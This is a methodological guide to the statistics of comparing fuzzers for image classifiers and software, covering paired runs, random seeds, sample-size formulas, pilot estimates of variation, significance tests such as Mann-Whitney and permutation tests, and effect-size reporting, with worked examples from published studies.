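Running two fuzzers on the same models and starting images, which is called pairing, can make the difference between their results vary much less between repeats. If a model is unusually fragile, both fuzzers find more failures on it, and the extra failures cancel when one result is subtracted from the other.

If two results each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated results (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014, *Designing comparative experiments*).

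In the invented case, σ² is 29. Suppose fuzzers A and B each make one run on each of ten models, with no models in common. The difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2 × 29/10), or 2.4 points. If both use the same ten models and samples, and a fragile model or an easy sample raises both failure rates equally, 20 of the 29 units of variance cancel in the difference. The correlation is 20/29, or 0.69, and the standard error falls to √(2 × 9/10), or 1.3 points. Without pairing, the experimenter would need 32 models per fuzzer to get the same standard error.

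Pairing removes only the effects that the two fuzzers share. The gap between them can still vary, because one model may be weak against rotation and another against blur, which helps different fuzzers. Zhi and colleagues found that the ranking of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz could even reverse when the starting images changed. An experimenter who pairs runs on a single model can measure the gap there very precisely and still not know whether it would be half as large, or reversed, on the next model. Pairing runs on each of ten models gives ten gaps, and their scatter shows how much the gap varies from model to model.

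Both fuzzers load the same saved weights and the same list of starting images. If the budget is set in time, they also need equally fast machines. *Sources of Variation* recommends that laboratories working together each carry out one complete copy of the experiment. The same approach works here if every machine runs both fuzzers.

### Sharing the random seed

Extending pairing to the random seed, for example by starting both fuzzers with 42, gains little when the fuzzers are different programs. Even if both use the same generator and so receive the same sequence of numbers, they use the numbers for different things. DeepHunter might use the third number to choose a rotation, while TensorFuzz might use it to set the noise on one of 784 pixels. A number that gives DeepHunter a lucky rotation therefore has no bearing on how well TensorFuzz does, and the correlation ρ between their results stays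 close to zero.

Sharing seeds can make a comparison much more precise when the two programs are nearly identical. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The correlations between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, accounting for the pairing narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the effect on wealth inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027], which excludes zero. But the two versions differed by only one policy, and Sharma expects a smaller gain when the compared algorithms use the seed for different random processes.

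Two versions of one fuzzer that differ only in a rarely used rule, such as Equalized Sampling's limit, also start with identical runs if they share a random seed. Once the rule applies, feedback through the pool can make the runs diverge, so the correlation between their results may not last through a long run. It is more likely to last in methods that treat each starting image separately, where the experimenter can give every image its own random seed so that a change on one image doesn't shift the random numbers for the next.

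Running fuzzers A and B with the same seed numbers does no harm, but analysing the runs as pairs can make the comparison less precise. Treating five runs of A and five of B as five pairs leaves only five differences from which to estimate the spread. If the paired results are uncorrelated, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% wider than it would be for two independent groups. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, on the grounds that a useless pairing does no harm, but when only the random seed varies and the fuzzers are different programs, it is better to analyse the runs as two groups.

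Using the same seed for both fuzzers also doesn't make a comparison of single runs fair. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that the same seed can affect different methods very differently. Seed 42, for example, may happen to favor one fuzzer over the other.

### A worked case with ten folds of images

In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepHunter and SINVAD with two other generators, DeepFault and AdvGAN, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepFault alters images to excite neurons that it has linked to wrong labels, and AdvGAN trains a neural network to produce misleading alterations. For each dataset, the team used one pretrained model, drew ten separate sets, or folds, of 100 correctly classified images, and ran every generator on every fold.

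The "ten repeats" in this study change the starting images and the random draws together, while the model stays the same. In the formula, *m* is 1, *i* is 10 and *r* is 1. This design suits a claim about how the generators perform on other images with the same model, because the scatter across folds includes variation from both the images and the random draws. The design can't show how much of the scatter comes from each. To separate the two, the team could have run each generator twice on every fold with different random seeds. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates σ²<sub>run</sub>. Subtracting half of that estimate from the variance of the ten fold averages gives an estimate of σ²<sub>image</sub>.

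Mzoughi and colleagues recorded every value, but their results table contains only averages, without the spread across folds. A reader can still roughly estimate how much the choice of images matters.

#### A gap of two points

On ImageNet, DeepHunter found failures for 34.0% of the starting images and AdvGAN for 32.0%. Even if neither used any random numbers, another 1,000 images would have given slightly different rates. For a share *p* of *n* independent images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.5 percentage points for each generator. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation from resampling the data on three classification tasks. The standard error of the difference, treating the two results as unrelated, is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points.

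The gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally good generators would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Mzoughi and colleagues describe the two rates as similar, and the averages support no stronger claim. DeepHunter's figure is also an average over six coverage criteria, so some of its configurations may have done better than AdvGAN and others worse.

Random draws that affect each image separately don't add to the 1.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a generator found a failure for an image, the two parts always add up to *p*(1 − *p*). Randomness that affects many images at once does add to the error. DeepHunter's shared pool can affect many images within a fold, and AdvGAN's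 training can affect all the folds. If one trained AdvGAN generator was used for all ten folds, a lucky training run would have raised every result, and the spread across folds would not show it.

The unpaired calculation ignores a strength of the design, which is that all the generators worked on the same folds. What matters for a paired comparison is the number of images on which the two generators disagree. For a small gap, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of that number divided by the number of images. The averages are compatible with very different answers (taking DeepHunter's average as if it came from one run):

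| Overlap between the images with failures | Images on which the generators disagree | Standard error of the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 320 of AdvGAN's are among DeepHunter's 340 | 20 | 0.4 points |
| No more than chance would produce | about 440 | 2.1 points |
| None | 660 | 2.6 points |

A gap of 2 points would be more than four standard errors if the overlap were complete, and so hard to attribute to the choice of images, but less than one standard error if there were no overlap. The result for each image, or at least the ten differences between the generators' fold results, would show which case applies.

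#### A gap of 28 points

On MNIST, AdvGAN found failures for 99.1% of the starting images and DeepHunter for 71.4%. The same unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gap of 27.7 points is about 19 standard errors. The missing spread hardly matters here, because even if DeepHunter's rate had a standard deviation of 20 points across folds, the average of ten folds would have a standard error of 6.3 points, less than a quarter of the gap. All ten folds used the same model, but retraining would reverse the order only if it changed the gap far more than anything in the invented case.

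#### Other datasets

Repeating the tests on more MNIST folds could not have shown how DeepFault would rank on CIFAR-10. It came last on MNIST, with failures for 1.0% of the starting images, and first on CIFAR-10, with 90.0%. The reason is unclear because the model changed along with the dataset. The small LeNet-5 network classified MNIST images, the deeper VGG16 classified CIFAR-10, and the larger EfficientNetB3 classified ImageNet. Running both LeNet-5 and VGG16 on the same dataset would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the images.

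For ImageNet, Mzoughi and colleagues also had to adapt the generators DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN to larger images and a newer network. They could not adapt SINVAD successfully, and its 100% failure rate came from invalid images, some of them entirely black.

Three datasets are also too few to treat as a random sample of all datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use three to five, which gives statistical tests across datasets very little power. Treating each dataset as a separate case is safer. For these models, AdvGAN found failures for clearly more images than DeepHunter on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (83.8% against 72.0% on CIFAR-10), but the published averages don't show a clear difference on ImageNet.

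## How many runs to make and how to spend the computing budget

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the smallest difference the experimenter wants to detect, relative to the coefficient of variation (CV). Each fuzzer needs about 27 runs if that difference equals the CV, 11 if it is twice the CV, and about 95 if it is half the CV. On CIFAR-100, 95 runs would occupy one machine for eight days with the fastest configuration that Vekariya and colleagues tested, and for 20 months with the slowest.

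### From a pilot to a fixed plan

The experimenter first makes a few pilot runs to estimate the CV. These runs use the same model, starting images and budget as the main experiment, and differ only in their random seed. If five runs of fuzzer A find 930, 980, 1,000, 1,030 and 1,060 failing images, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 50, so the CV is about 5%.

The next step is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, which depends on practical matters such as running time. On CIFAR-100, a run guided by neuron coverage took 19 times as long as one guided by the distance from the class average. Hardly anyone would accept that delay for 5% more failing images, so an experiment to choose between the two doesn't need to detect a 5% difference. If two versions of a fuzzer are equally fast, though, even a 5% gain is worth detecting, because the user gets it without waiting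 longer.

The pilot can't establish how large a lead to plan for. With a CV of 5% and five runs of each fuzzer, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a true lead of 5% could easily be measured as anything from −1% to 11%. An experimenter who plans for a lead of 11% when the true lead is 5% will make far too few runs.

The experimenter calculates the number of runs from the CV and the chosen difference, then records that number, the random seeds, the budget and the outcome to compare. The plan should also say how to handle runs that crash. Zhang and colleagues requested 100 runs of their empty test program on Google's cloud, and only 65 lasted the full 23 hours. If slow runs are more likely to be cut off, excluding interrupted runs makes the fuzzer look better than it is. Restarting each interrupted run with the same random seed avoids this.

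Pilot runs can count towards the total if the experimenter used them only to estimate the CV. If the experimenter also used them to pick the best settings, they can't count, because the winning settings probably did well in those runs partly by chance.

#### Adding runs until the result is significant

Fixing the number of runs in advance protects against the common mistake of testing after ten runs, finding no significant difference, adding ten more and testing again. If two fuzzers are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and repeated testing raises the overall chance of getting one. With tests after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs, that chance is about 14%. With ten such tests it is about 19%, and if the experimenter kept adding runs and testing indefinitely, a false positive would eventually occur every time.

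Stopping early is acceptable if the plan allows for it. An experimenter who tests after 10 runs and again after 20 can require a *p* value below 0.029 both times, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly declaring a winner at about 5%.

### The sample-size formula

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per fuzzer:

$$n \approx \frac{1.80}{\left(\Phi\left(\frac{P}{\sqrt{2}\cdot CV}\right)-0.5\right)^2}$$

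*P* is the difference between the two means as a percentage of the baseline's mean, and CV is the baseline's coefficient of variation. The term with Φ is the probability that a single run of the better fuzzer beats a single run of the other, which is 1 minus the chance of a wrong order calculated earlier. Subtracting 0.5 gives the better fuzzer's advantage over an even chance. This advantage is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of runs needed.

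The constant 1.80 depends on how sure the experimenter wants to be. It equals (1.645 + 1.645)²/6. The first 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the fuzzers are equal, and the second to a 95% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of size *P* if it exists. The 6 comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups of results using only their order.

When *P* and CV are both 5%, the fraction inside Φ is 0.71, so Φ is 0.76. That is 0.26 above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. The square of 0.26 is 0.068, and dividing 1.80 by 0.068 gives about 27 runs.

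| Difference *P* | CV | Chance that one run of the better fuzzer wins | Runs per fuzzer | Runs for a two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 92% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 5% | 76% | 27 | 32 |
| 5% | 10% | 64% | 95 | 114 |
| 2% | 5% | 61% | 146 | 175 |

The constant 1.80 is for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Most comparisons should allow for either fuzzer to win, so the last column uses 2.17, which adds about a fifth to the number of runs. Accepting a power of 80% lowers the one-sided constant to 1.31. The comparison in the second row would then need 20 runs, but it would miss a real 5% difference one time in five.

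The formula is an approximation that Zhang and colleagues consider valid for about ten runs or more. Below that, it overestimates the number needed. Φ can't exceed 1, so the formula never gives fewer than 7.2 runs, even for two fuzzers whose results don't overlap at all.

The formula also assumes that both fuzzers vary equally, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the baseline is DeepHunter, with a CV of 3%, and the new fuzzer varies as much as TensorFuzz, with a CV of 16%. To detect a 10% difference, the formula gives 8 runs with only the baseline's CV. Using both CVs, by replacing √2·CV with √(3² + 16²), gives 34. A pilot should therefore include both fuzzers.

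#### What a given number of runs can detect

Many experimenters know how many runs they can afford and want to know what those runs will show. Solving the formula for *P* gives about 1.2 times the CV for 20 runs and about twice the CV for 10. (For a two-sided test, the multiples are 1.3 and 2.6.)

Zhang and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable improvement in the number of inputs that AFL++ executes, using the CVs from their fixed-seed runs. With 20 runs, it was 3.5% on openssl, where results were steady, and 53% on the colour-management library lcms. On their empty program in the cloud, where only the machines varied, it was still 4.25%.

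For classifiers, the upper limits on the CV calculated earlier from Zhi and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. If DeepHunter's failure counts have a CV of 3%, ten runs can detect a 6% difference between two versions of it. If TensorFuzz's have a CV of 16%, ten runs can detect only differences of about 33% or more, and detecting a 10% difference would take 62 runs.

### How far to trust a CV from five runs

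A coefficient of variation (CV) estimated from five runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. A measured CV of 5% is therefore compatible with a true CV between 3% and 14%. To detect a 5% difference, the experimenter would need 13 runs in the best case and about 190 in the worst.

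Ten pilot runs narrow the range for the true CV to between 3.4% and 9.1%, which means the experiment needs 15 to 80 runs. This is still wide, and a longer pilot soon uses as much computing as the experiment. Planning with a higher CV than the measured one is a precaution that takes less computing. Multiplying a five-run estimate by 1.56 gives a value that the true CV exceeds only one time in five. In the example, that means planning with a CV of 7.8% and making about 59 runs instead of 27.

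Combining several small pilots can also give a more precise estimate of the CV. If seven versions of one fuzzer have about the same CV, averaging their variances from five runs each narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1.35 times the estimate. The assumption that the CVs are similar needs some support, though. Zhang and colleagues found that in ordinary software, the variation in code coverage depended on the program under test and not on the fuzzer, which would justify combining different fuzzers. But TensorFuzz's failure counts varied several times as much as DeepHunter's on the same classifiers, so it is safer to combine only versions of the same fuzzer.

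### The floor set by counting

With very few runs, the Mann-Whitney test can't give a significant result, however large the difference is. Suppose an experimenter runs two equally good fuzzers three times each and ranks the six results. The first fuzzer's results can occupy three of the six ranks in 20 equally likely ways. They take the top three ranks in one of these and the bottom three in another, so the probability of perfect separation is 2/20, and the smallest possible two-sided *p* value is 0.10.

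*SoK* gives an example in which one fuzzer has coverage values of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 and the other has 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Nobody would attribute this gap to chance, but the test uses only the fact that three results rank above the other three, not the size of the gap. Four runs per fuzzer allow 70 arrangements and five allow 252, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.029 and 0.008 respectively.

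| Runs per fuzzer | Smallest two-sided *p* value | Share of pairings the worse fuzzer may win in a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | never significant |
| 4 | 0.029 | none of 16 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| 20 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 127 of 400 (32%) |

*Significance means a two-sided p value below 0.05. A pairing sets one run of each fuzzer against each other.*

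Four runs are enough for the Mann-Whitney test only if every run of A beats every run of B. Yet *SoK* found that 22 of the 150 papers it reviewed used the test with five runs or fewer.

The floor on *p* values matters more when an experiment makes many comparisons, because a strict correction for multiple testing requires smaller *p* values. Zhang and Sui's batch-size experiment had five runs per configuration and compared 28 pairs of configurations on CIFAR-100. The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false winner, requires the smallest *p* value to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. With five runs per configuration, the *p* value can't go below 0.008, so no pair could have passed. On TinyImageNet, with 45 pairs, the threshold was even lower.

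Zhang and Sui therefore switched to the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false winners among the declared ones. With this correction, a *p* value of 0.008 is significant if at least 5 of the 28 pairs, or 8 of the 45, reach it. The switch was reasonable, but it weakens the guarantee. Seven runs per configuration would have lowered the smallest possible *p* value to 0.0006 and made the stricter correction usable on both datasets.

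### Five, ten, twenty or thirty runs

According to *SoK*, the most common numbers of runs in published fuzzing papers are one, three, five, ten and twenty. Few of these numbers were chosen by calculation. Five runs is about the minimum that can produce a statistically significant result. Zhi and colleagues used five for classifiers, as did Zhang and Sui. *SoK* recommends ten or more, because a significance test has little power with fewer. It also cites advice from Marcel Böhme and colleagues to test at least ten programs ten times each, and preferably twenty programs twenty times each. FuzzBench defaults to twenty runs, and Klees and colleagues generally used thirty in their own experiments.

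Zhang and colleagues object that such numbers are conventions, chosen without a defined threshold. Their formula supports the objection, since 20 runs are more than enough to detect a difference of three times the CV but far too few to detect a difference of a tenth of the CV.

In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) tested whether fewer than 30 runs would be enough. They compared eight configurations of AFL and its descendants on 42 small programs, each with one known bug, and measured how long each configuration took to find it. They used statistical tests to rank the configurations on each program, then averaged the ranks. After ten runs, AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and FairFuzz, which were both clearly ahead of AFLFast. After 30 runs, AFL++ was further ahead and the other three were level.

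The change may reflect more than luck in the first ten runs. More runs also give the tests more power, so differences that were too small to count after ten runs can start to affect the ranks. The study can't separate the two effects, but a paper that stopped at ten runs would have reported a different ranking. Fewer than 30 runs may be enough when the outcome is a count of failing images rather than the time to find a single bug, which varies enormously. For every configuration, some bugs took almost the full 24 hours longer to find in the slowest run than in the fastest.

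The ranking also changed with the length of the runs, and Paaßen and colleagues advise runs of at least eight hours for the programs they tested. If computing time is short, they would shorten the runs before reducing the number of repeats. Thirty runs of eight hours take as much computing time as ten runs of 24 hours.

More runs do not make up for a narrow choice of programs. When Paaßen and colleagues drew random subsets of 35 of their 42 programs, some subsets still produced a substantially different ranking.

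### What the runs cost

Vekariya and colleagues published running times for their coverage criteria on CIFAR-100, for 15,000 iterations on a machine with one mid-range graphics card (GPU). Multiplying these times by the number of runs shows how long it would take to repeat a single configuration.

| Coverage criterion | 1 run | 10 runs | 27 runs | 95 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 126 minutes | 21 hours | 2.4 days | 8 days |
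| Neuron coverage | 2,406 minutes | 17 days | 45 days | 159 days |
| 1,500 sections of each neuron's range | 9,354 minutes | 65 days | 175 days | 617 days |

Comparing two configurations requires a set of runs for each. The runs are independent, so ten machines can finish them in a tenth of the time for the same total cost. If each run's budget is set in iterations rather than time, several runs can also share a machine, because slowing a run down doesn't reduce its number of iterations.

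Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing test programs that reveal differences between the fuzzers. They say explicitly that they don't intend for everyone to make more runs, since by their formula some comparisons would need thousands. An experimenter can also save time in several other ways, each with its own drawback.

#### Fewer configurations

Dropping the slowest configurations saves the most computing time. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiments, a run took between 128 and 152 minutes with the three fastest criteria and 52 hours with the 1,500-section criterion, averaged over the four datasets. The rule for picking images hardly affected the running time. Running each of the 12 configurations with the 1,500-section criterion once therefore took about 26 days. In 36 days, they could have run all 36 configurations with the three fastest criteria ten times each.

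Dropping a criterion means the study no longer covers it, but here that loss looks small. On all four datasets, fuzzing guided by the distance from the class average covered more of the 1,500 sections than fuzzing guided by the sections themselves (79.8% against 75.8% on CIFAR-100). Each figure probably comes from a single run, but there is no sign that the extra weeks helped.

#### Shorter runs

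Shortening each run saves computing time and can also reduce the variation between results, because guided runs diverge over time. However, the findings then apply only to the shorter budget. For example, the ranking of AFL and AFLFast on nm reversed between 6 and 24 hours, which more six-hour runs could not have shown.

A short run can also create an artificial limit, as the budget of 15,000 iterations probably did on SVHN. With 3,000 iterations, a fuzzer that picks one image per iteration could reach at most 30% of the 9,860 MNIST starting images. Cutting the number of starting images in proportion to the iterations avoids this. With 2,000 images and 3,000 iterations, the fuzzer still picks each image about 1.5 times on average, and the run takes about a fifth of the time. However, the choice of images then adds a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points to a failure rate of 79%, compared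 with 0.4 for the full set. If both fuzzers use the same 2,000 images, part of that error cancels in the comparison.

#### Batched fuzzing

Testing many images at once can make repeated runs much faster. Zhang and Sui's batched variants processed all 199 TinyImageNet starting images together in one minute. Their baseline had one minute for each image, or 3.3 hours in total. Thirty runs would take half an hour with a batched variant and about 100 hours with the baseline.

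Batching also changes how the fuzzer behaves. As the batch size grew, each image went through fewer rounds of alteration within the minute, and failures per image fell. A result for batches of 199 may therefore not hold for batches of 10, and fuzzers being compared should use the same batch size. An old fuzzer rewritten to work in batches is a new baseline, and its results may differ from the original's.

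#### Repeating only the close contests

Extra runs are most useful where the result is in doubt. In Zhang and Sui's main comparison, the doubt is about which of the two batched variants is better, since both were far ahead of the baseline. One run of a variant on all six networks takes six minutes, while one run of the baseline takes more than seven hours. If the CV is 3%, detecting a 2% difference between the variants would need 55 runs of each, or 11 hours in total. Five runs of the baseline would be plenty, though they would take 37 hours.

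Researchers who decide which comparisons are close after seeing the results risk adding runs until something is significant. Setting a rule in advance prevents this. For example, they could decide that if two fuzzers are within 10% of each other after five runs, each gets 30 new runs, and only the new runs count in the significance test.

#### Models that separate the fuzzers

Zhang and colleagues recommend making a few exploratory runs on many candidate programs, then spending the main budget on those where the fuzzers differ clearly. In their data, the number of runs needed depended heavily on the program. Telling AFL and AFL++ apart by coverage would take about 7 runs on libpng and 169 on the encryption library mbedtls. Across 20 programs and 11 fuzzers, 20 runs were enough to tell apart 55% of the fuzzer pairs. On every program, it would take more than 20 runs to tell apart at least two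 of the fuzzers descended from AFL.

The pilot can also reveal classifiers on which one fuzzer already scores close to the maximum. Equalized Sampling found failures for 99.4% of the starting images on CIFAR-100, so a better picking rule could gain at most 0.6 percentage points there. On GTSRB it found failures for 83.1%, so a better rule could gain up to 16.9 points.

Choosing models this way biases the size of the result. If an experimenter tries 20 models and keeps the five with the largest gaps, the average gap on those five will be larger than the typical gap, even if new runs confirm all five. The experimenter should select models by the size of the gap and not by which fuzzer wins, exclude the exploratory runs from the final analysis, and name the models left out. A model on which two fuzzers perform alike is also informative, because a user with a similar model has no reason to switch.

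## Averaging, comparing and reporting the runs

In this invented example, two fuzzers, A and B, each make five runs on the same classifier, with the same starting images and budget but a new random seed for each run. The results show how much we can conclude from five runs.

| Fuzzer | Failing images in runs 1 to 5 | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412, 455, 390, 470, 433 | 432 | 433 | 32 |
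| B | 401, 378, 440, 365, 396 | 396 | 396 | 28 |

A's mean is 9% higher, but its worst run found fewer failing images than three of B's.

### Mean or median

The mean is the right summary when the total over many runs matters. A team that plans 100 runs to collect failing images for retraining can expect about 43,200 from A and 39,600 from B. The median describes a typical run, since half the runs lie above it and half below.

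The mean and the median differ when a few runs are extreme. If A's best run had found 1,470 failing images instead of 470, perhaps by making near-copies of one picture, the median would stay at 433 but the mean would rise to 632, which is not close to the result of any run.

The median is usually the better summary of time to first failure. If three of five runs find a failure after 4, 9 and 31 minutes and the other two reach the one-hour limit without finding one, the median is 31 minutes. The mean is unknown, and averaging only the three successful runs would understate it at about 15 minutes.

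Extreme runs also distort measures of spread such as the CV, so Zhang and colleagues report the quartile coefficient of dispersion beside it. This coefficient is (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)/(*Q*₃ + *Q*₁), where a quarter of the runs lie below *Q*₁ and a quarter above *Q*₃. For results that follow a bell curve, it is about two thirds of the CV. In the fixed-seed runs on sqlite3, a few extreme runs pushed the CV to 107%, but the quartile coefficient was only 4.7%. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which describes a platform for comparing fuzzers, recommends reporting several statistics because no single one is perfect.

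### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

A's standard deviation of 32 measures how much individual runs vary, so another run of A would typically find about 32 more or fewer failing images than the mean. More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but don't make it smaller.

The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. For A's five runs it is 32/√5, or about 14, and with 20 runs it would be about 7. Reporting the same runs as "432 ± 14" rather than "432 ± 32", without naming the measure, makes the fuzzer look more than twice as steady.

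A 95% confidence interval is a range around the mean, calculated from the standard error. If an experimenter repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. With five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the mean, giving 392 to 472 for A and 361 to 431 for B.

Two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. With eight runs each and the same means and standard deviations, the intervals would be 405 to 459 and 372 to 420, which overlap, yet a *t* test would give a *p* value of 0.03. The confidence interval for the difference is the one that matters. For the five runs each of A and B, the difference is 36 with a standard error of 19, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −8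 to 80.

*SoK*, by Moritz Schloegel and colleagues, surveyed 150 fuzzing papers and found that 73% contained no measure of uncertainty.

### What 20 wins out of 25 support

Setting every run of A against every run of B gives 25 pairings, and A wins 20 of them. The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the share of pairings that A wins, with ties counted as half:

$$A_{12}=\frac{\text{wins}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_A\,n_B}=\frac{20}{25}=0.80$$

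The A12 statistic estimates the probability that a random run of fuzzer A beats a random run of fuzzer B. A value of 0.5 means that neither fuzzer has an advantage, and by a common convention a value above 0.71 is a large effect. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* reports large effects "in most cases" but gives the criterion as A12 > 0.5, which a negligible advantage would also meet. Without the A12 values, readers can't tell whether the advantages it found were large.

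A12 measures how often one fuzzer's runs beat the other's, regardless of the size of the difference. On the program jsoncpp, Zhang and colleagues measured an average coverage of 641 units for the fuzzer LibFuzzer, with almost no variation, and 638 for AFL, with a standard deviation of about half a unit. Nearly every LibFuzzer run must have covered more than the AFL runs, so A12 is close to 1, but the difference in coverage is only 0.5%. A report therefore needs to give the difference in failing images as well as A12.

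The Mann-Whitney test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as 20 wins if the fuzzers were equally good. In that case, all 252 ways of dividing the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 38 of them, one group wins at least 20 pairings, so the two-sided *p* value is 38/252, or 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The ten runs are weak evidence that A is better and no evidence that the two are equal. The confidence interval of −8 to 80 includes a true lead for A of 20% as well as a small lead for B. If A's true lead were the measured 36, five runs each would still give a significant result less than 40% of the time. By the sample-size formula, detecting that lead reliably would take about 25 runs each.

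Even with thirty runs, a sizeable difference between two fuzzers can also fail to be statistically significant. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes in gif2png, an image converter, and AFL found a median of 39, but the *p* value was above 0.05.

To show that two fuzzers are practically equal, the experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 20 failing images (5%), and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With standard deviations of about 30 images, fitting the interval within that margin would take about 20 runs of each fuzzer, even if their measured means were identical.

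A user who has to choose between fuzzers A and B now should still pick A if both need the same resources, because A is more likely to be the better one. Publishing the claim that A outperforms B requires more runs.

### Four tests on the same ten numbers

| Test | What it uses | Two-sided *p* value for A and B | Smallest possible *p* value with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | the order of all ten results | 0.15 | 0.008 |
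| Permutation test on the means | the sizes of all ten results | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Bootstrap | resampled results | depends on the version | no fixed limit |
| Paired Wilcoxon | differences within pairs | not applicable | 0.06 |

The permutation test splits the ten results into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways and compares the group means. The means differ by at least 36 in 26 of these splits, so the *p* value is 26/252, or 0.10. This value is lower than the Mann-Whitney value because the permutation test uses the sizes of the differences, and A mostly won by wide margins.

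A bootstrap draws five results at random from A's five, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for B, records the difference between the two means, and repeats this thousands of times. The range covered by the middle 95% of these differences is a 95% confidence interval. *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of how the choice of test programs affects fuzzer comparisons, describes the bootstrap as an alternative way to assess significance.

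The paired Wilcoxon test is for matched runs, such as runs of both fuzzers on the same ten sets of images. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. In the example, run 1 of A isn't matched to run 1 of B, so any pairing would be arbitrary, and the result depends on which one is chosen. Pairing the results in the order listed gives a *p* value of 0.31, while pairing them from lowest to highest gives 0.06. Five pairs can't reach significance in any case, because the smallest possible *p* value is 2/32.

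*Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a study of automatic software tuning, describes the Mann-Whitney test as weak because it ignores pairing. This criticism applies to experiments whose paired results rise and fall together, but not to runs that differ only in their random seeds.

#### The case against Mann-Whitney

In *SoK*, Schloegel and colleagues recommend permutation and bootstrap tests over Mann-Whitney. They argue that the *t* test needs roughly normal results, especially with only about ten runs, and that Mann-Whitney avoids this assumption but has low power in small samples, as in their example of three runs against three. Permutation and bootstrap tests use the actual values without assuming normality. None of the 150 papers in the survey had used either.

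The argument is weaker for the permutation test than for the bootstrap. With three runs against three, the permutation test, like Mann-Whitney, can't give a *p* value below 0.10, so it would also miss the gap in that example. A bootstrap would detect the gap, but only by treating each fuzzer's three results as its full range of outcomes.

Five results are also too few for a simple bootstrap. For the gap between A and B, it gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 69, which excludes zero, even though a gap this large occurs in one out of ten random divisions in the permutation test. Resampling five values understates the standard error by about 11%, and the simple method ignores the uncertainty from estimating the spread with so few runs. Schloegel and colleagues propose a version that resamples the *t* statistic, which reduces this problem. With about five runs per fuzzer, an exact permutation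 test is safer.

Despite their advice, the standard recommendation is still Mann-Whitney with A12, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats from the software engineering researchers Arcuri and Briand. Klees and colleagues had already named the same two alternatives in 2018 but left open which test was best. Zhang and colleagues cite *SoK* but use Mann-Whitney because it doesn't assume normality, though a permutation test doesn't either. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which describes a software library fuzzer run by several AI agents, gives the same reason for using Mann-Whitney. Even the online checklist that accompanies *SoK*, fuzz-evaluator's *Fuzzing Evaluation Guidelines*, accepts either Mann-Whitney or a bootstrap.

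With ten or more runs, the choice between the *t* test and the Mann-Whitney test matters little if the distribution of results has an ordinary shape. For normally distributed results in large samples, Mann-Whitney needs only about 5% more runs than the *t* test to detect the same difference.

#### When two tests disagree

The Mann-Whitney test and the *t* test can disagree on very skewed results because they test different hypotheses. *AI-Driven Fuzzing for Vulnerability Assessment of 5G Traffic Steering Algorithms* (2026) compared an AI-guided fuzzer with conventional testing of software that distributes mobile phone traffic, using 300 runs of each. Most runs found no critical failures and a few found many. The AI-guided runs found 200 in total and the conventional runs found 189. The Mann-Whitney test gave a *p* value of 0.002 and the *t* test gave 0.373. The published averages reproduce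 the *t* test's value only if the test is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.75.

The study treats the Mann-Whitney result as the more reliable evidence of superiority. That result supports the claim that a random run of the AI-guided fuzzer is more likely to beat a random run of conventional testing than to lose to it. But someone who wants as many critical failures as possible from 300 runs cares about the total, and the difference of 11 between the totals is well within chance. The test and the totals most likely differ because the AI-guided fuzzer found something in more of its runs, while conventional testing had more of the rare runs with many failures.

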